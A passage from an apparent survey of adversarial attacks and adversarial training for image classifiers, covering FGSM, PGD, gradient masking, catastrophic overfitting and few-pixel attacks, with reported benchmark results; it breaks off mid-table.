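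On ImageNet with $\varepsilon = 16/255$, FGSM gave Inception v3 an error rate of 65% and the basic iterative method 78%. A targeted version that repeatedly steps towards the class with the lowest probability fooled the network on more than 99% of images, but its examples transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues tested examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 on a second copy trained from a different random start. The second copy misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the basic iterative ones and 13% of the targeted ones. They suspected that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's weights.

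### Printing and photographing the examples

To work outside a computer, the perturbations also had to fool the network after being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed original and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to the same Inception v3 network. They did not adapt the attacks to printing.

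| Attack, ε = 16/255 | Accuracy on image files | Accuracy on photographs | Successful examples undone by the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Each row is based on 102 randomly chosen images, and accuracy on photographs of unchanged images was 71% to 80%. Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The iterative attack, which almost never failed on image files, became the weakest, while FGSM remained almost as effective as before.

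A second experiment used only images on which the attack had worked with at least 80% confidence before printing. Photographing the prints undid 5.1% of the FGSM examples, a smaller share than in the first experiment, but 60% and 87.5% of the examples from the two iterative attacks, a larger share than before. High confidence before printing seems to depend on fine adjustments between pixels that a camera blurs. Tests with simulated distortions support this. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

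An attacker can also take the camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with a handheld iPhone and limits on pixel changes from 2/255 to 16/255, but computed the loss from the network's predictions for the photographed prints. This reduced accuracy on photographs to zero in many cases, though the same examples worked poorly as image files. So the 2016 result came from optimizing the attacks for image files, rather than from any inherent fragility of repeated steps.

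### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also brought adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each batch of 32 with attacked versions. They chose $\varepsilon$ at random for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed value resisted only attacks at that value. Accuracy on unchanged images fell by less than one percentage point.

When they trained and tested with FGSM, the network did better on attacked images than on unchanged ones:

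| Attack used in training and testing | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy on attacked images, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the correct label | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 73.4% |

FGSM always computes its perturbation from the correct label in the same simple way. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to predict the label from the perturbation, which they called label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it didn't. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to have attracted attention. The effect disappeared with repeated steps, or with a one-step attack that didn't use the true label, so they advised against testing defences with ordinary FGSM.

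The explanation may be incomplete, because the experiments in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) produced the same effect without using true labels. In those networks, a small step along the gradient sometimes lowered the loss, as FGSM does in the two-pixel example. This alone could make accuracy higher on attacked images than on unchanged ones.

Label leaking aside, one-step training didn't protect against repeated steps. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the network trained on one-step examples kept 73.9% accuracy under the same one-step attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the iterative version of the attack, accuracy was 1.5% for the trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues were partly reassured because iterative examples transferred poorly, which suggested that an attacker without the weights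 would have to use one-step attacks, which the trained network resisted.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin, showed that this hope was mistaken. Training on a one-step attack can lower the training loss in two ways. The network may become robust, or the network's loss may curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient no longer helps the attacker. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and it had also caused defensive distillation to fail.

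They compared the one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 images. The single step reached 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found on ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was also lower on the adversarially trained network, at 0.02 compared with 0.13. That network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so a flat loss can't explain why the single step did worse on it.

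If the target network's gradients are useless, an attacker can use another network's gradients instead. The next table gives error rates on 10,000 images for one-step examples at $\varepsilon = 16/256$, computed from the gradients of either the target itself or an ordinary Inception v4.

| Target network | Made on the target itself | Made on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
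| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The white-box attack is stronger against ordinary networks, as expected, but the black-box attack is stronger against adversarially trained ones. This reversal on ImageNet had also appeared, to a small degree, in the 2014 MNIST results. Examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weak against networks that had never had adversarial training, so the training had weakened the attack itself as well as making the network more resistant to it.

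Tramèr and colleagues also introduced a white-box attack that takes a small random step, to move the image away from the sharply curved region, before computing the gradient. With the same limit on the total change to the image, it fooled networks more often than ordinary FGSM did, both with and without adversarial training.

One proposed defence adds examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken the attack that produces these examples, because that attack doesn't use its gradients. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers had no access to its weights. The method was meant for such black-box attacks and left open how to resist an attacker who has the weights.

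### PGD and the min-max problem

Aleksander Mądry and four co-authors addressed white-box attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wrote adversarial training as one problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each image that causes the most loss. The outer part trains the weights on the images changed this way. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The formula's value also measures how well the training has worked. If it is low, even the worst permitted changes cause little loss on average.

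Seen this way, FGSM training fails because one step solves the inner problem badly. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead. For an ℓ∞ limit, PGD takes the same steps as the basic iterative method but normally starts from a random point within the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* presents it as a nearly universal test. As *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) summarises the argument, a network trained to resist PGD should also resist a wide range of other attacks. This holds only for perturbations in $\Delta$, so training against attacks that change few pixels needs a different set.

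Adversarial training first succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues warned against drawing broad conclusions from results on MNIST, where rounding every pixel to black or white makes a network similarly robust without adversarial training.

PGD training takes a lot of computation because every step requires another forward and backward pass. With ten steps, each update of the weights takes about eleven such passes, compared with two for FGSM training. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples for ImageNet in 2016 and saw no benefit. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first paper to apply PGD training to ImageNet, and the training ran on 53 machines in parallel.

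### How researchers measure robustness now

A defence that looks strong under one attack may only have disabled that attack. Since 2020 the usual test has been AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, which combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them targeted. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. The fourth, Square, searches at random without using gradients, so masking gradients doesn't stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

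RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, accept it as a useful common test but object to using it to compare training methods, because the entries differ in network design and training time. The leading entries are also increasingly trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, some of which may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

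Pan and Yao therefore trained the same network, a ResNet-18, with 21 methods and no additional data. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to eight grey levels ($\varepsilon = 8/255$), the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.49%, from PGD training with averaged weights. Nine years after the min-max paper, a network of this size trained on CIFAR-10 alone still fails on about half of the test images under these attacks.

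### One-step training returns

The cost of PGD training led researchers back to single steps. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues reused one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update. In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that FGSM training could work after all if the attack began at a random point. It chooses a random perturbation $\delta_0$ within the limit, takes one gradient step from there and clips the result:

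$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

This is close to the random-step attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used to expose gradient masking, now put to work in training.

Wong and colleagues also described a failure of one-step training called catastrophic overfitting. For many epochs, or passes through the training data, the network becomes steadily more robust. Then its accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero, often within one epoch. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises, so a developer who tests only with FGSM will not notice the failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records a run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

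Random starts make the collapse less likely but don't rule it out. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy in 2020, known as GradAlign. They reasoned that one step is enough when the gradient points in much the same direction throughout the permitted region. Their method measures this with the cosine similarity between the gradients at the original image and at a randomly shifted one, which You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, write as

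$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the random shift. Training then penalises low values. A linear loss gives a value of 1. In the two-pixel example, the gradients at (0, 0) and (2, 3) have a cosine of −0.95, so they point in nearly opposite directions and a single long step is bound to mislead. The drawback is that training has to differentiate through the gradients themselves, which takes further backward passes.

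### One-step methods under equal conditions

Pan and Yao compared how well these remedies work, training every method three times for 100 epochs each. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for nine of the methods.

| Training method | Unchanged images | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |
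| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images. LIET removes information about the label from the attack, which is similar to the advice Kurakin and colleagues gave about label leaking. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise than usual and doesn't clip the resulting perturbation. It did about as well as GradAlign in a third of the time.

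Networks trained with plain FGSM score well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one saved before a collapse. Instability still shows in the spread between runs. For a method called ELLE, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training with much less computation, but this depends on which PGD result one uses. They describe weight averaging as part of the common set-up, yet they list PGD with and without it, and averaging improves the PGD result by six points. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods score slightly below PGD with averaging and take less than half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, LIET and PGD with averaging are about level (19.9% and 19.8%), but NuAT drops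 to 10.2%. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, although they have published the code for the whole comparison.

The two middle columns also show a limit of using PGD as a universal test. Every method does worse under AutoAttack than under 50 steps of PGD. The gap is less than four points for PGD training with averaged weights but 13 points for SSAT, which would look like a good method if PGD were the only test.

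### Choosing the step size from the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network on steps of different lengths. The network, which had trained on FGSM steps of 8/255, classified images well after a step of 6/255 but badly after one of only 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and consider it previously overlooked, though Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016 that training at one fixed $\varepsilon$ protects only at that value.

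Their method, SORA, chooses the step length from the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $p$ its sign and $H$ the table of second derivatives. Along the FGSM direction, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

$$J(x + \alpha p) \approx J(x) + \alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^\top H p$$

Computing $H$ would take far too long, but a comparison of two gradients gives the only part of it that matters here. If $g'$ is the gradient after a step of length $\alpha_0$, the loss peaks at

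$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^\top g' / \lVert g \rVert_1}$$

In the two-pixel example, $g$ is (0.1, 0.05), and after a step of 4 in both pixels it becomes (−0.1, −0.15). The fraction $p^\top g' / \lVert g \rVert_1$ is then −0.25/0.15, or about −1.67, and $\alpha^*$ is 4/2.67 = 1.5. A step of 1.5 raises the loss to 2.11, whereas the full step lowered it to 1.8. If the loss is linear, the fraction equals 1 and there is no peak, so the method uses the longest allowed step.

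Adversarial training already computes the gradient at the attacked image to update the weights, so obtaining both gradients takes almost no extra computation. SORA keeps a running average of the fraction and applies it to the next batch. After a random start, SORA allows steps of up to $2\varepsilon$ and moves each pixel value by a random portion of the chosen step length.

The cosine similarity between the same two gradients can warn that accuracy under FGSM and PGD is about to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the divergence was visible. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but requires additional computation.

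SORA's clearest advantage is on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, while N-FGSM and another recent method, AAER, ended below 2%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet the lead was much smaller, 18.6% compared with 15.5% and 17.2%. The other methods used the best settings from earlier papers. Teymourian and colleagues report that they tuned these methods further but found no settings that worked on both PathMNIST and the standard data sets.

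In further PathMNIST experiments, removing SORA's curvature-based step length reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixels reduced it only to 45.4%. These results suggest that adapting the step to the network matters more than varying it randomly. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used the maximum step nearly all the time, so the curvature estimate can't explain much of its performance there.

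### A trigger or a drift of the weights?

Two other papers from 2026 propose different causes for the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone adds a small pattern to part of the training data so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that the collapse happens because FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class and the network learns to recognise that pattern instead of the object, which is another case of label leaking.

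They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, twice the usual limit, where collapse is more common. FGSM training with a random start ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. They then added a penalty that pushed each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With the penalty, training didn't collapse, and the final accuracy under PGD was 34.0%.

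A second experiment used a standard remedy for backdoors, one epoch of training on unchanged images after a collapse. This made the network trainable again, and all three runs finished with about 34% accuracy under PGD. Zhao and colleagues caution that the collapse tends to come back after such a repair.

They also found that collapsed networks have outlier weights, far larger than the average for their layer, and suspected that these weights produce the response to the trigger. Penalising the outlier weights prevented collapse in all three runs, and accuracy under PGD was 36.2% at the end. Networks trained with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at this limit.

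One of Zhao and colleagues' measurements fits the trigger account less well. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards, although a pattern that identifies the class should keep them apart. They argue that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

During plain FGSM training at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, Pan saved the network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its recent weights. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, but its accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% under PGD throughout.

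Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, yet the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. Averaging the weights over time cancels much of it.

This suggested a simple repair, which is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan tried it on a new one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs, ending at about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With the reset available, all four runs finished between 50.2% and 50.6%, though it was triggered in only one of them. In that run, with a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch too late and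 the network ended at 7.9%. Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, the method he had used to study the drift, because there the average eventually drifts too.

The accounts conflict over where the damage is. If it were confined to a few outlier weights, restoring them should repair the network. Pan restored the fifth of the weight tables that had changed most, and accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. He concludes that the damage is spread widely. His experiment does not quite test the outlier explanation, because the tables that changed most may not contain the individual outliers that Zhao and colleagues penalised.

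They also disagree about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A trigger is a shortcut that makes attacked images easier to classify, and Tramèr and colleagues had likewise described gradient masking as a way to reach a low training loss. Pan found no such reduction at the collapsed end of his line. However, he trained with smoothed labels, which discourage very confident answers and may have hidden some of the benefit of a shortcut.

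Pan followed 1,000 images individually and found that 16% of those the network had initially classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with a small margin between the correct class and the next tended to fail first, and a second training run produced a similar order. These results also differ from a premise of SORA, which corrects the step for all images at once because Teymourian and colleagues regard the collapse as sudden and universal.

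The successful fixes don't show which of these explanations is correct. Discouraging class patterns, limiting outlier weights, shortening the step and resetting the weights can each prevent a collapse, but a fix can work for reasons other than the one its designers had in mind. Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests at twice Pan's limit, so the two papers may also have studied collapses with different causes.

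## 2016 to 2026: attacks that change even fewer pixels

JSMA changed about 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit on average, and its search over pairs of pixels took too long for ImageNet. Later sparse attacks change fewer pixels and also work on large photographs. Most of them combine gradients with search, because a gradient alone is a poor guide to which few pixels to change.

### Why few-pixel attacks are hard to compute

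An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel and only has to choose the direction of each change. An ℓ0 limit also requires the attacker to choose which pixels to change, and these choices depend on one another. There are about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Song, Go and colleagues (2026) describe finding the most influential pixels as NP-hard in *SegPAR*, so every known exact method can take impractically long on large images.

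PGD avoids such a search by moving gradually through the permitted region. This works under an ℓ∞ limit because every point on the straight line between two permitted perturbations is also permitted. Under an ℓ0 limit, the points between them usually aren't permitted. If the limit is 20 pixels and two perturbations change entirely different sets of 20, the perturbation halfway between them changes 40. An attack under an ℓ0 limit therefore has to jump from one set of pixels to another.

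The second difficulty is that each change can be too large for the gradient to predict its effect. An FGSM step of 8/255 moves a pixel by 3% of the brightness range, whereas a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white. Suppose that brightening a grey-scale pixel by $v$ raises the loss by $2v - 3v^2$. The derivative at the original image is 2, so the linear estimate of the rise is $2v$. For a change of 0.03, the estimate is 0.06, close to the true rise of 0.057. For a change of 1, the estimate is 2, but the loss falls by 1.

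Researchers also differ in how they count changes. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that many sparse attacks count a pixel's three colour values separately, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. The limits $k$ below are in whole pixels. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, consider any such count too strict, because a barely visible change counts as much as a full one.

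### Removing pixels instead of adding them

The few-pixel attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* starts with every pixel free to change and removes pixels from that set, whereas JSMA starts with an unchanged image and adds pixels to the set it changes. The attack first uses Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack to find a small successful perturbation. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient at the attacked image. It permanently returns the pixel that contributes least to its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It repeats these steps until the ℓ2 attack can no longer reach the target class.

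When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and removed the pixel with the smallest change, the final perturbations contained 1.5 times as many pixels. Each round starts from the previous solution, so the attack took only two to ten times as long as their optimised version of JSMA.

The attack's advantage over JSMA grew with the difficulty of the target class. For the easiest wrong class on MNIST, it changed 8.5 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 17 and 20. For the hardest class, it changed 33, while they changed 100 and 180. It was the first published attack to make an ImageNet classifier assign a chosen class by changing few pixels. On average, it changed 48 of an image's 89,401 pixels when any wrong class was enough, and 410 when the target was a random class. Reaching the least likely class took about 5,200 pixels, or 6% of the image.

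### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took the limit to its extreme. Their attack needs the probabilities that the network gives to each class but no gradients. It describes a change to one pixel by five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, and improves these by differential evolution, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

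1. Create 400 candidate changes with random positions and colours.
2. Create 400 new candidates, each by combining the numbers of three randomly chosen existing ones.
3. Compare each new candidate with the old one in the same place on the list, and keep whichever gives the target class the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the target's probability exceeds 50%.

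For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the search instead lowered the probability of the correct class. A full run takes about 40,000 queries per image and target. The search compares each new candidate with only one old candidate, which keeps the candidates varied and makes the search less likely to end with a mediocre solution.

An attacker who changes only one pixel could also search exhaustively. If each colour channel is limited to 0 or 255, there are eight possible colours, and testing each at every position of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. The same search for two pixels would take about 34 million.

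In the best-known result, changing one pixel fooled three networks on an average of 68% of CIFAR-10 images. Each network was tested on 500 images from a modified test set on the competition website Kaggle, and some of those images were already blurred, rotated or speckled with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, under somewhat stricter conditions, the success rates were 23% to 35%. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16% of images, with an average confidence of only 23% in the wrong class. The attack therefore failed on most images in the standard test sets, but it is still surprising that changing one pixel in 51,529 is ever enough.

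### Gradient steps with a cap on pixels

In 2018, Apostolos Modas and two colleagues published SparseFool, which again uses gradients. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and looks for the change with the smallest ℓ1 norm that crosses it. This favours changing few pixels because, as explained earlier, an ℓ1 limit concentrates the change where the derivative is largest. According to Heshmati and colleagues, SparseFool also keeps each pixel value within the valid range. But it has no fixed cap on the number of pixels, and cutting down its perturbations to meet such a cap makes it much weaker.

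In 2019 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein adapted PGD to the ℓ0 limit. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image, then keeps the $k$ most-changed pixels and resets the rest to their original values. This ensures that at most $k$ pixels change, but resetting most of the image can make the final change quite different from the one the gradient indicated.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) compared both attacks with later ones at $k = 20$. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool left 17.5% of images correctly classified and PGD₀ left only 0.4%. On ten networks adversarially trained against other kinds of attack, SparseFool left 49% to 65% correctly classified and PGD₀ left 17% to 40%, while a combination of newer attacks left only 5% to 17%. A developer who tested only with PGD₀ would have greatly overestimated these networks' resistance to few-pixel attacks.

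### Random swaps

Sparse-RS, which Croce and four colleagues presented in 2022, does not use the gradient. It starts with $k$ random pixels and randomly sets each of their colour values to its minimum or maximum. In each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, whose colours it chooses the same way, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps up to 80% of the $k$ pixels per step at first and only one or two near the end.

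With 10,000 queries per image, Sparse-RS fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every test image at $k = 20$. It doesn't use gradients, so useless gradients don't affect it, but it needs many queries. Zhong and Liu found that its performance dropped sharply below about 100 queries, which makes it unsuitable for generating examples during training.

Song and colleagues extended few-pixel attacks to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or sky. The attacker sees only the labels, not probabilities. The attack divides the image into regions by predicted class and trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose which pixels to change in each region and their new colours. The agent gains reward for each newly mislabelled pixel and loses reward when a mislabelled pixel returns to its original label.

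On street scenes, the attack reduced the PSPNet network's mean overlap between predicted and correct regions (1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.06. It changed 3.5% of the pixels and used about 920 queries per image. SETR, a newer type of network, kept an overlap of 0.48 under a similar attack.

### Sparse-PGD and a combined test

Zhong and Liu wanted a gradient attack that was strong after few steps, so that they could train on its examples. They split the perturbation into two parts:

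$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here $p$ contains a colour change for every pixel, and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each of the $k$ pixels that actually change and a 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel.

The colour changes have no limit except the valid range, so sparse-PGD can improve them with ordinary sign steps, as PGD does. Gradient steps can't adjust the mask directly, because each entry must be 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a continuous score for every pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient steps and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged. If it stays unchanged for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones.

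The attack has two versions. One updates the colours of only the $k$ selected pixels. The other updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when the mask first includes it. Neither version is best on every network.

Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS into a standard test called sparse-AutoAttack, modelled on AutoAttack. Each of the three attacks runs for up to 10,000 steps.

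Sparse-PGD can also change whole rows, square patches or other shapes instead of scattered pixels. Zhong and Liu used this to test how visible a few-pixel change has to be. They limited the attack to a fixed shape and capped how far each colour value could move. On an ordinary ImageNet network, changing 1,747 pixels in the shape of a letter "A" reduced accuracy to 2% with a cap of 8/255. Changing a circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy only to 44% under the same cap, and to 9% when the cap was raised to 64/255. An attacker who changes fewer pixels generally has to change each one more, which makes the changes easier to see.

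σ-zero, presented in 2025 by Antonio Cinà and colleagues, including Biggio, handles the count of changed pixels differently. It replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. Heshmati and colleagues use a function of this kind in their own attack:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\delta_i^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a change of 0.5 adds almost exactly 1 to the sum, as it would to a true count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.005. Minimising the sum pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects the large ones.

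### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training for an ℓ∞ limit gives little protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. Zhong and Liu therefore trained networks on sparse-PGD examples, using 20 attack steps per batch and a higher pixel limit than in the tests. They call ordinary adversarial training with these examples sAT. A second version, sTRADES, also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked image.

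The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at $k = 20$. The sparse-PGD column shows the stronger of its two versions on each network.

| Training | Unchanged images | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks (PORT) | 84.6% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1-APGD) | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
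| On PGD₀ examples | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| On sparse-PGD examples (sAT) | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| On sparse-PGD examples (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training on PGD₀ examples failed much as FGSM training had. The network resisted PGD₀ and some other weak attacks, but stronger ones fooled it on most images. Sparse-PGD training gave real protection, since the ordinary network misclassified every image under the combined test. But the sAT network classified about 75% of images correctly under sparse-PGD and only about 35% under random search, so testing it with sparse-PGD alone would make it look about twice as robust as it is.

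Zhong and Liu attribute this gradient masking to the shape of the permitted region. After each step, the attack must return to exactly $k$ changed pixels, which can take it far from the direction of the gradient.

The training also worked on larger images. On 500 photographs from a 100-class version of ImageNet, with 200 changed pixels allowed, the sAT network was 61% accurate under sparse-AutoAttack, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. But protection against scattered pixel changes only partly extends to changes arranged in other shapes. The sTRADES network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27% when the attack changed a single patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Training on such patches raised it to 56%.

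Twenty attack steps per batch take a lot of computation, so researchers have also tried single-step training under an ℓ0 limit. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) addresses the risk that such training ends in catastrophic overfitting, as it can under an ℓ∞ limit, and proposes smoothing the loss to prevent it.

### Proposals and acceptance rules

A random search can beat a gradient attack by 40 points, even on a network whose gradients the attacker knows. To explain this, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every few-pixel attack as a search with two parts: a proposal rule that picks the next set of pixels and colours to consider, and an acceptance rule that decides whether to move there. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts every one, even if it makes the attack worse, while Sparse-RS makes proposals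 without the gradient and accepts only improvements.

A simplified example in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule matters. In it, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels would help the attack, which may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of those are helpful. The gradient contains no information about which pixels help. An attack that accepts every proposal succeeds only when it happens to have ten helpful pixels at once, which occurs at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it never loses a helpful pixel it has found. Finding the first takes about 20 attempts, and finding the tenth takes about 45.

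The paper also gives a bound on the error of the linear estimate. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when $m$ falls below zero. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$ and the attack changes that pixel's colour values by $v$, then

$$\left|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

$\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin, $C$ is the number of colour values per pixel, usually three, and $\lambda_i$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. In the grey-scale example above, $C$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 6, so the bound is 3, which equals the error for the full change.

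If each colour value could move by only 8/255, the predicted change in the margin would be up to 32 times smaller, but the bound on the error would be about 1,000 times smaller. The prediction is therefore much more reliable for small steps. For a full change, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain is greater than $\lambda_i C/2$. The researchers did not estimate $\lambda_i$ for real networks, so we can't tell from the bound alone how often this happens.

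### How far the gradient can be trusted

They compared linear predictions of changes in the margin with the true changes on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. They ran a search on images not used for evaluation and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took 64 images on which the attack had not yet succeeded and tested the effect of adding each possible pixel and of removing each changed one.

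The table shows the results before step 1,000. The first two columns of numbers are rank correlations. A value of 1 means the gradient puts the pixels in the right order, 0 means its order is no better than chance, and a negative value means its order tends to be reversed. The last column shows how often the gradient's sign gives the best of the eight extreme colours, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

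| Networks | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Best colour found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
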